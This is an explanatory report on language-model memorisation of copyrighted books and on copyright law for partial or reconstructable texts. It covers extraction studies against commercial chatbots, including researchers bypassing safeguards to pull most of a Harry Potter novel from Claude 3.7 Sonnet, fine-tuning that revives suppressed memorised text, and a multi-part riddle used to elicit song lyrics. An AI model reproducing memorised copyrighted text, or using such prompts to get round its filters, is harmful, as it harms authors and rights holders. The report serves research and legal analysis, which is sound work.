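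These figures also show how often a model can infer ten consecutive tokens exactly, which has rarely been measured. The rate was 1.84%, so inference alone would rarely restore one of COCA's ten-word gaps. But the model saw only the preceding 50 tokens and none of the text that followed, so the rate would probably be higher with the full surrounding text.

The researchers paired titles from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with its 2025 prequel, *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They first removed quotations of older works from the later book, such as the repeated quotations of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then found the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining 50-token passage. They counted any passage in the older book with a higher probability as memorised.

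The resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the earlier study's 0.1%. They are plausible because ordinary text is even less likely. At an average of 2.4 bits per token, an estimate from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, a 50-token passage has a probability of about 10⁻³⁶.

By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Much of the memorised text is impossible to extract in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of producing it, and at 1,000 attempts a second these would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted exactly, and 18.7% nearly exactly.

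Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it both passes the comparison with unseen text and could realistically be generated by someone. The distinction may matter in court because Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect judges to treat a model as containing a copy only if extraction is straightforward.

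### Commercial chatbots

Companies train chatbots to answer requests rather than continue a text, and many add filters against reproducing copyrighted material. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each one the first sentence or two of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. They bypassed safeguards to get some of their results.

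They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appeared in the output in the right order. The software first joined matching stretches separated by a few differing words, then counted only those at least 100 words long. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching stretch | Cost of the requests to continue |
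|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table does not rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 scored 4% because it refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have stored the rest of the book. That 4% is still about 3,200 words, longer than many short stories.

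Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most runs recovered at most 10% of the book, even though Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. None of the four models could get past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel by Courtney Milan. They also failed on the negative control, *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which came out in July 2025.

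Without a copy of the book, a reader can easily mistake a failed extraction for the original text. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to continue George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a fluent scene with the right characters and similar events, but its recall was exactly zero.

All four models date from 2025, so the results may not apply to their successors. Newer models may have memorised more, as newer versions of Llama did. But their developers may also have improved the filters, or reduced memorisation by removing duplicate texts from the training data.

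### The dispute over fine-tuning

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported that models could reproduce most of some books from plot summaries. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, training the finished models a little further to expand a summary into a full passage. In the main experiment, the training passages came from Haruki Murakami's books and the test passages from 51 books by 32 other authors. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book by the researchers' measure, and the longest unbroken run was more than 460 words.

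To calculate coverage, Liu and colleagues divided each book into passages of 300 to 500 words and had the model write 100 versions of each passage from a summary of that passage. They counted a word of the book as covered if it was in a run of at least five words that matched any of these outputs.

Cooper, first author on the studies of open-weight models described above, disputes the result in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), arguing that five words are far too few because any writer could come up with a phrase like "two cups on the table". In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

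Another problem is that the summaries are about half as long as the passages and describe the events in the same order, with the characters' names. Liu and colleagues discounted matches that repeated five consecutive words of the summary, but this doesn't exclude matches the model produced by rearranging the summary's words. In an invented example from Cooper, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match the book without having memorised anything.

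Cooper also points out that Liu and colleagues did not run the procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how large these effects are. A reader also could not use the output as a substitute for the book. The matching fragments are scattered through about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and writing the summaries and finding the matches requires a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that generating the text for all 81 books in the study cost more than $11,000 with GPT-4o alone.

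Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine extraction and finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text, but disputes the coverage figures.

The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not cite Cooper's critique, but it does include a breakdown by length that Cooper had said was missing. In the main experiment, average coverage was 48.5%, made up as follows:

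| Length of the matching run | Share of the covered words |
|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% |

Runs of 50 words or more covered only about 3% of a typical book, which largely supports Cooper's objection to the averages. Coverage was much higher for a few famous books. GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was 91.9%, and runs of more than 50 words alone covered 68.9% of the book. For *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, such runs covered 43.6%. These runs exceed the 37-word standard, so the claim that a fine-tuned model can reproduce most of a book holds for at least one title.

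The current version also includes two tests of how much coverage could arise by chance. Two unrelated books covered each other by 0.9% on average. The fine-tuned models' outputs for one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated book, so common phrases may account for about 11 points of a typical score. This second test doesn't address the problem with the summaries, because the outputs came from summaries of a different book.

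Another of the paper's experiments gives some idea of the combined effect. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of real novels, its output still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, with no matching run longer than 18 words. Some of that could be memorised text in small pieces, but phrases from the summary and common expressions could explain much of it. Testing a book published after the training period would better show how much they explain.

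Their results for Llama 3.1 405B are harder to dispute. Before Meta trained the model as a chatbot, its output covered up to 92% of a test book and included a run of 2,680 words. Chatbot training reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The percentages have the weaknesses that Cooper describes, but nobody could reconstruct 2,680 consecutive words from a summary. Chatbot training seems to have made the memorised text harder to extract without removing it from the weights.

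### What extraction means for a text with gaps

Anyone can download a language model that writes out nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. If a publisher released the novel with ten words missing in every 200, the gaps would therefore protect almost nothing. Larger gaps, shuffled words, or words replaced with codes would not help either, because a determined user could still get the text from the model.

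For books that a model has memorised less well, a release with gaps could make extraction easier. None of the extraction studies above gave a model the text on both sides of a gap in a memorised book. Their results still allow a rough estimate, because a ten-word gap is about 13 tokens long, much shorter than the 50 tokens in the standard test. The next table converts the probability of getting 50 tokens right into the probability of getting 13 right. It assumes that every token is equally hard to predict, which is never quite true of real text.

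| Probability of 50 correct tokens | Average probability per token | Probability of filling a ten-word gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.6% | 84% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 87.1% | 17% |
| One in a million | 75.9% | 3% |
| 10⁻²¹ | 38.0% | 0.0003% |

In a passage that barely counts as extracted, a model would therefore fill about one gap in six correctly on the first attempt. At the other end of the table, a passage can count as memorised under the matched comparison and still be almost no help in filling gaps.

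The visible text would probably raise these rates. The gain for *Beloved*, from about 12.5% to nearly 80%, came entirely from giving the model more of the novel's text, and a release with gaps already includes such text. COCA leaves about 250 tokens between gaps. Mistakes would also matter less than when a model writes out a whole book, because the author's text resumes after each ten-word gap even if the model filled it incorrectly.

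A release can also help people check extracted text. Someone who extracts a passage from a model without owning the book may need up to 1,000 attempts, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* points out that nothing in the outputs shows which attempt is right. The text after a gap rules out many wrong answers. A hashed release would be even more useful, although it contains no readable words. Few wrong words match even a two-character code, so software could pick out the correct attempt and mark nearly every error in it. This check would have shown within a sentence that GPT-4.1's scene from *A Game of Thrones* was invented.

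The model has not memorised most books, so an attacker cannot use memorisation to recover them. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and its average coverage, so obscure books are generally safer than famous ones. To recover a little-known or newly published work, the attacker has to rely on inference and any side information in the release.

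A publisher cannot easily be sure that a particular book is in this safer group. Extraction may fail only because the prompt was too short, as with *Beloved*, or because a chatbot refused, as GPT-4.1 did. A book may also leave the group later. The 2025 novels used as negative controls were safe from these models because the training data ended before they were published, but a later model may train on them, and a publisher cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

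## Legal evidence: when partial or recoverable text counts as a copy

Copyright law sets no recovery rate above which a text counts as a copy. Judges ask whether the text contains enough of the author's own expression, and a model that restores 40% of the missing words may have produced a protected passage or only common words such as prepositions. Most of the relevant rulings concern newspapers, music and chatbots, so applying them to a text with gaps takes some guesswork.

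### How few words copyright can protect

The leading European case involved Infopaq, a Danish company that scanned newspapers for its clients and printed each search term with the five words on either side. In 2009, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that copyright could protect such an eleven-word extract if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation, and left the Danish courts to decide whether it did. The court also held that copyright does not protect single words, because an author's creativity lies in choosing, arranging and combining them.

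Iacino and colleagues point out that the number eleven came from the facts of the case and is not a minimum. German courts have reached quite different results for short texts. The table combines examples from Iacino and colleagues, Raue and Schöch's *Zugang zu großen Textkorpora des 20. und 21. Jahrhunderts* (2020), and a judgment on song lyrics by LG München I, Munich's regional court, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). In that case, GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI.

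| Text | Words in German | Court and year | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan, "A canopy bed as hand luggage" | 4 | Düsseldorf, 1964 | Yes |
| Slogan, "Thalia tempts into reading" | 4 | Mannheim, 2009 | No |
| Slogan, "When the house has wet feet" | 6 | Cologne, 2016 | No |
| Rhyming couplet about living in Munich | 13 | Munich, 2009 | Yes |
| Opening lines of the song "Männer" | 15 | Munich, 2025 | Yes |
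| Chorus of the song "36 Grad" | 25 | Munich, 2025 | Yes |

Iacino and colleagues concluded in 2024 that German courts had protected very short texts only in exceptional, older cases. The 2025 judgment suggests that protection is slightly broader than that, at least for lyrics. The court found the 15 words of "Männer" original because all four lines begin with the same word and contrast men's outward strength with their inner fragility. Few ten-word passages in a novel are patterned so carefully. The words missing from the *Good as Gold* example, a question about a condominium and the start of the next sentence, would probably not qualify for protection on their own.

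A restored gap must, however, be considered together with the text around it. In *Infopaq*, the judges added that several unprotected extracts can infringe if their "cumulative effect" may be to reconstitute lengthy fragments that reflect the work's originality. Copyright does not protect single words such as "sails", "his" and "taken", but if a model guesses them correctly and software puts them back where the author had them, they complete a passage that is protected.

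Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in a case about Perlentaucher, a website that summarised newspapers' book reviews and borrowed phrases from them. It agreed that copyright does not protect individual words and short phrases, but it criticised the lower court for ignoring how much of each summary the website had borrowed. In the end, only the summaries that stayed too close to the original reviews infringed.

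This reasoning is a problem for COCA even if nobody fills the gaps. The 190-word passages between gaps are far longer than anything in the table, and in a novel they would almost certainly contain protected expression. Iacino and colleagues advise against releasing sequences of more than ten words for this reason. In Europe, gaps of this kind probably don't take a text out of copyright. In the United States, a corpus like this can rely on fair use, a flexible doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

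### Releasing a text that someone could rebuild

Even making an altered text involves copying, because software must load the original into memory. Iacino and colleagues conclude that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers this step for researchers with lawful access to the work. Those researchers may publish the result without restrictions only if it contains no original passages, the source is not too easy to reconstruct, and the author's individual style is not recognisable.

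Iacino and colleagues give more than one answer to how easy reconstruction must be for a text to count as a copy. In their discussion, they consider it sensible to count only reconstructions that take a "reasonable effort", but add that copyright law currently has no such standard, so a copy that somebody can reconstruct apparently remains a copy however much work it takes. In their conclusions, they require only that nobody can reconstruct the source with "trivial effort".

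The choice matters for several of the formats in the earlier experiments:

- A complete list of a book's three-word sequences would fail even the most lenient test wherever the overlaps are unambiguous, because a short program can join them.
- BERT embeddings might pass the "trivial effort" test, since an attacker must train a network to decode them. They would probably fail the "reasonable effort" test, because a competent programmer could do this.
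- A table of word counts for a whole novel should pass both tests, because the table does not contain enough information to determine the text.

The "reasonable effort" test comes from Raue and Schöch, a law professor and a digital humanities professor who summarised two expert workshops. They ask whether users could restore the original with proportionate effort, because only then would the release threaten the author's ability to exploit the work. This test seems the most workable of the three. A rule that ignored effort would forbid almost everything, because endless trial and error can produce any text. The "trivial effort" test would permit too much, because one skilled person can publish a decoding program that makes recovery trivial for everyone else.

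In *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing*, Amalvy and colleagues also argue that copyright law requires practical rather than absolute irreversibility, so releasing a text as shortened word codes is lawful if reversing them would take disproportionate technical effort. They note that no statute sets a minimum level of security. They may well be right, but the cases they cite concern newspaper extracts, a music sample and Google's book search. They read *Infopaq* as requiring a copy of identifiable expression and do not discuss its passage on cumulative effect, the part most likely to count against a release that software can decode.

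The result of any effort-based test also changes with technology. Iacino and colleagues acknowledge this, but it is unclear what a publisher should do about it. A release that was safe from the language models of 2020 may be easy to restore in 2026, and by then other people will have copies.

Iacino and colleagues consider an example in which one team releases the odd-numbered words of a text and another releases the even-numbered words. A reader with both files has the full text, whether or not the teams coordinated. Iacino and colleagues think that neither release should lose its status if the teams worked independently. If the teams coordinated, a judge might find that both infringed.

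#### Stray passages and recognisable characters

A large collection of short extracts will probably contain a few that are original enough for copyright protection. Raue and Schöch suggest that German law excuses these as insignificant accessories, on the grounds that nobody reads a huge corpus and an average user would not notice them.

The Munich judgment weakens this argument. OpenAI argued that the lyrics were incidental to its training data as a whole. LG München I replied that the exception requires a main work to which the copied material is incidental, and that OpenAI had not explained why a training dataset should count as a work. Iacino and colleagues themselves conclude that derived text formats are not original compilations, because software generates them by fixed rules. If other courts follow Munich, the people who publish such formats may be unable to use this defence.

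The condition about recognisable style comes from *Pelham*, a 2019 case about a two-second rhythm sample, in which the EU's highest court held that using a sample is not reproduction if listeners can no longer recognise it. It is not clear exactly how this applies to novels. Iacino and colleagues point out that if it were enough to recognise which book an extract came from, a library catalogue would infringe copyright. They think the test should be whether readers can recognise the creative elements of the text, so that a title or a famous character's name would not infringe.

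A detailed set of annotations might still reproduce protected parts of a novel. Raue and Schöch note that copyright can protect a novel's plot lines, its characters' traits and the relationships between them. Amalvy and colleagues treat annotations as technical data outside the original work, which is convincing for a label such as "person" or "place" but less so for a complete record of the characters' relationships and what they do to each other.

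Authors also have a right to object to distortions that harm their legitimate interests. Iacino and colleagues consider this a real risk for shuffled texts, because a reader might get a false impression of the author's opinions or ability. They also give the counterargument that shuffled novels are not meant to be read.

### How much of a book Google's snippets revealed

*Authors Guild v. Google*, which a US appeals court decided in 2015, is unusual because the plaintiffs tried to recover withheld text. Google had scanned millions of books and let users search them. For each search term, it showed at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page. It also permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten.

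Under these rules, about 79% of a book (7/8 of 9/10) could in principle appear in some search. The plaintiffs entered many different search terms and recovered far less. The judges found that even with a lot of manpower, searching produced only disconnected fragments totaling no more than 16% of a book. They ruled that the snippets were fair use, partly because they did not give readers a substitute for the book.

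The judges therefore considered what people could recover in practice rather than in theory, much as Raue and Schöch propose. The ruling helps a publisher whose release is about as fragmentary as Google's snippets. It helps less if the publisher releases 95% of the text, as COCA does, because a novel in that form is readable without any restoration.

The 16% figure also predates modern language models. Someone repeating the attempt today could ask a model to fill the gaps between the snippets. The model probably couldn't infer much of the missing text, because masked models did very badly when 80% of the tokens were missing. It could recover much more if it had memorized the book, but it isn't clear that judges would hold Google responsible for that.

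### Who is responsible for a reconstruction

A publisher who releases original passages is responsible for them even if no one fills the gaps. If the release contains no such passages but software can easily rebuild them, the *Infopaq* reasoning on cumulative effect could still make the publisher liable. Otherwise, the company that operates the model or the person who uses it is more likely to be responsible.

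OpenAI argued in Munich that users, not the company, were responsible for what ChatGPT wrote. GEMA's lawyers had asked simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of" a named song, with web search disabled or on versions of the chatbot that did not search. OpenAI replied that a user can provoke a chatbot into writing almost anything, and demonstrated this with a riddle in 13 parts. Among other things, OpenAI asked for another word for "without breath", six times six, and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers formed lines from the choruses of two of the songs.

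LG München I thought that the riddle supported GEMA's case, because it showed how much a user has to steer the model when the words must come from the prompts. GEMA's short questions had revealed none of the lyrics. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data, designed the models and operated them. It accepted that control could pass to a user who provokes an output.

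A request to fill the gaps in a novel falls between these two examples. The user supplies 190 of every 200 words, which heavily steers the output. If the model predicts the other ten from context, the case resembles the riddle. If it reproduces them from memorized training text, the words come from the company's model, as in the GEMA case. The output may be identical either way, so a court would need a negative control to tell the two apart.

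Amalvy and colleagues consider that rebuilding a creator's text with a masked language model would breach international copyright law, and that the user would be responsible. That is probably too broad. German law lets individuals make some copies for private, non-commercial use. OpenAI could not rely on this exception because it is a company, but a person who restores a chapter at home might have a better claim, unless the source was obviously unlawful or they post the restored chapter online.

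### Whether a model contains a copy

All of this concerns a model's output. A separate question is whether the model itself is a copy of the books it has memorised. If it is, a company could infringe copyright by making or downloading the model, even if nobody prompted it to produce the text.

#### The Munich judgment

GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, and OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on them. LG München I compared the lyrics with the output of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and concluded that the models had memorised them. It ruled out chance because of the lyrics' length and complexity.

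This evidence is fairly informal by the standards of the extraction studies, because the court relied on no negative control and 15 words is well short of the roughly 37 that researchers usually require. But researchers prompt their models with a long passage from the book, while GEMA's lawyers gave little more than a title, and it is hard to see how a model could infer four exact lines from that. The conclusion that the models had memorised the songs is therefore safe, even if the same method would be weak evidence of memorisation when a model fills a gap in the middle of a paragraph.

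The court then held that memorisation is reproduction. EU law covers copies "in any form", and judges already treat an MP3 file as a copy although it discards part of the sound. For the court, it was enough that people could make the lyrics perceptible again with technical help, even if this took special knowledge and full access to the model's parameters. It did not matter that the lyrics exist only as probabilities spread across those parameters, or that nobody can locate them there.

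OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made to prepare a training dataset. It held that the exception does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because those copies serve no further analysis and interfere with the songwriters' ability to exploit their work.

Errors in the output did not help OpenAI either. When asked for "36 Grad", the chatbot wrote the real chorus followed by an invented verse, and the court still found the song recognisable. A restored novel could infringe even if the model filled many of the gaps with the wrong words.

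OpenAI appealed to Munich's higher regional court, and the case was still under appeal in mid-2026.

#### The opposite result in London

A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images, a photo agency, argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge rejected this because the model's weights did not store or reproduce the images. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

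The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lemley and Cooper note that the London court was considering a different kind of model and different evidence. The Munich judges had lyrics that the chatbot had reproduced on request. The claimant in London argued that the model was a copy because of how the developers had trained it, which is a much weaker argument because most models retain little of most of their training data. The courts still seem to differ on what storage means, since the Munich court accepted probabilities as a form of storage and the London court emphasised that the weights contain no pixels.

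#### American rulings on regurgitation

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use. Neither had to decide whether the model was a copy, but both discussed regurgitation, the unwanted output of memorised text.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge called the claim that Meta's Llama models were themselves infringing adaptations of the plaintiffs' books "nonsensical". The judge then found that the models would produce no more than about 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Cooper and colleagues later estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. Both figures can be right, because the judge considered how much text the model would produce at once, while the researchers added up short passages from the whole book,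 many of them practically impossible to extract.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not claim that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had given users infringing copies of their books. Anthropic had added filters to prevent this. The judge assumed, without deciding, that the models had kept compressed copies of the books, and still found the training lawful. He also said that the authors would have a different case if users had seen infringing text. The later extraction of most of a *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore be important, though the researchers had to bypass safeguards to get it.

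### Copies that appear only some of the time

A model may reproduce a passage on one attempt in a thousand. Lemley and Cooper argue that American law has no ready answer to whether the passage is in the model on the other 999, because earlier technologies, such as compressed music files, give the same result every time.

The US statute requires a copy to be "fixed" in a material object, in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work. Lemley and Cooper find this definition a poor guide because, read literally, it covers only versions made with the author's authority, so no copy could infringe. They therefore reason from examples. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but nobody thinks Word contains the play, because the user would have to type all of it. A user can retrieve a stored file, however, by giving only its name. Their test is roughly how much information a person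 must put in to retrieve the work.

They apply this to three groups of books:

- **Books that are easy to extract.** Llama 3.1 70B can write out *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a few opening words, with the same result each time. They think a court would probably find a copy in the model.
- **Books that nobody can extract.** The same model produces only invented text when prompted with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. They see no copy in any meaningful legal sense, at least with current methods.
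- **Books that take hundreds or thousands of attempts.** They tentatively conclude that the model contains ingredients for a copy but not the copy itself.

For the last group, they compare the model to an enormous tree of possible continuations. They argue that if the one branch that matches the book is stored in the model, then so are all the others, and a model that fits on a single computer would contain more works than there are atoms in the observable universe. They also give the main objection, which is that training, not the user, made the memorised branch far more likely than the others. It may have a probability of one in a thousand, while every other branch has perhaps one in a hundred million.

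The objection seems stronger than they allow, because the number of attempts depends heavily on the prompt. In the tests on *Beloved*, a longer prompt made far more of the novel extractable, although the weights were the same. Under a test based on ease of extraction, a model could therefore go from not containing a book to containing it because somebody thought of a longer prompt. Lemley and Cooper accept that new methods will change the answer for particular books, and they call the result unsatisfying as policy. It may still be a good prediction of what American judges will do. (Lemley formerly represented the AI companies in both *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, as the article discloses.)

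German judges who followed the Munich ruling would probably decide the middle group differently, since it did not matter to that court how hard the text was to retrieve. The US Copyright Office also considers anything in a model's weights a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper object that it cited no case for this.

For a text with gaps, the amount of information in the prompt may matter more than the number of attempts. If someone gives a model 95% of a novel and it returns the other 5%, that would be poor evidence, by the reasoning about *Hamlet*, that the model contains the novel. A chatbot that supplies the whole book when given only the title is much closer to a stored file.

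### The case before the EU's highest court

A ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for Germany and the other member states. The first generative AI case to reach the court is *Like Company v. Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles. The Budapest judges asked the court four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

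On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommended that the Court of Justice of the European Union, which he advises, refuse to answer the questions about training. According to the court's press release on the opinion, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. In any case, the special right that press publishers have over online use does not cover training. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, nevertheless concluded that training on protected works involves acts of reproduction.

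The rest of the opinion concerns chatbots that search the web and answer using what they find. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar sees a possible infringement if an answer lets people skip the article or if the software gets past a paywall. Facts remain free for anyone to use. Web search is relevant to reconstruction because it can find missing words that a model has not memorised and cannot infer. A chatbot that filled a gap by copying the sentence from a website would be reusing that source, whatever the legal status of its weights.

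The EU court is free to disagree with the Advocate General. The case was still pending in mid-November 2026, according to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026). The Munich judges had declined to refer their own questions to the EU court, partly because they expected it to address the core of the problem in this case. If the court follows Szpunar's recommendation, it will leave open whether a memorised text in a model is a copy.

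### Text restored by inference alone

None of these cases involved a model that restored a protected passage from the surrounding words alone. The Munich judgment comes closest, because the court considered independent creation, the rule that two authors who happen to write the same thing do not infringe each other's copyright. The court rejected this defence because OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics and the models were repeating them. That reasoning leaves some room for the defence if a model has never processed the work.

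Someone who fills the gaps in a published text would have trouble claiming independent creation, because they have most of the text in front of them and are trying to match the rest. The *Infopaq* judges also considered whether extracts could add up to an original passage, and their reasoning does not depend on how a reader joins them. A correct inference would therefore probably count as a copy, at least in the EU, once it completes enough of the author's text.

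A wrong guess is less likely to be a problem by itself. If a model writes "taken" where the author wrote "caught", the rest of the sentence is still the author's. But a whole paragraph invented by the model may contain none of the author's wording, however convincing it sounds. A court could tell the difference only by comparing the result with the original, which the person who restored the text may never have seen.
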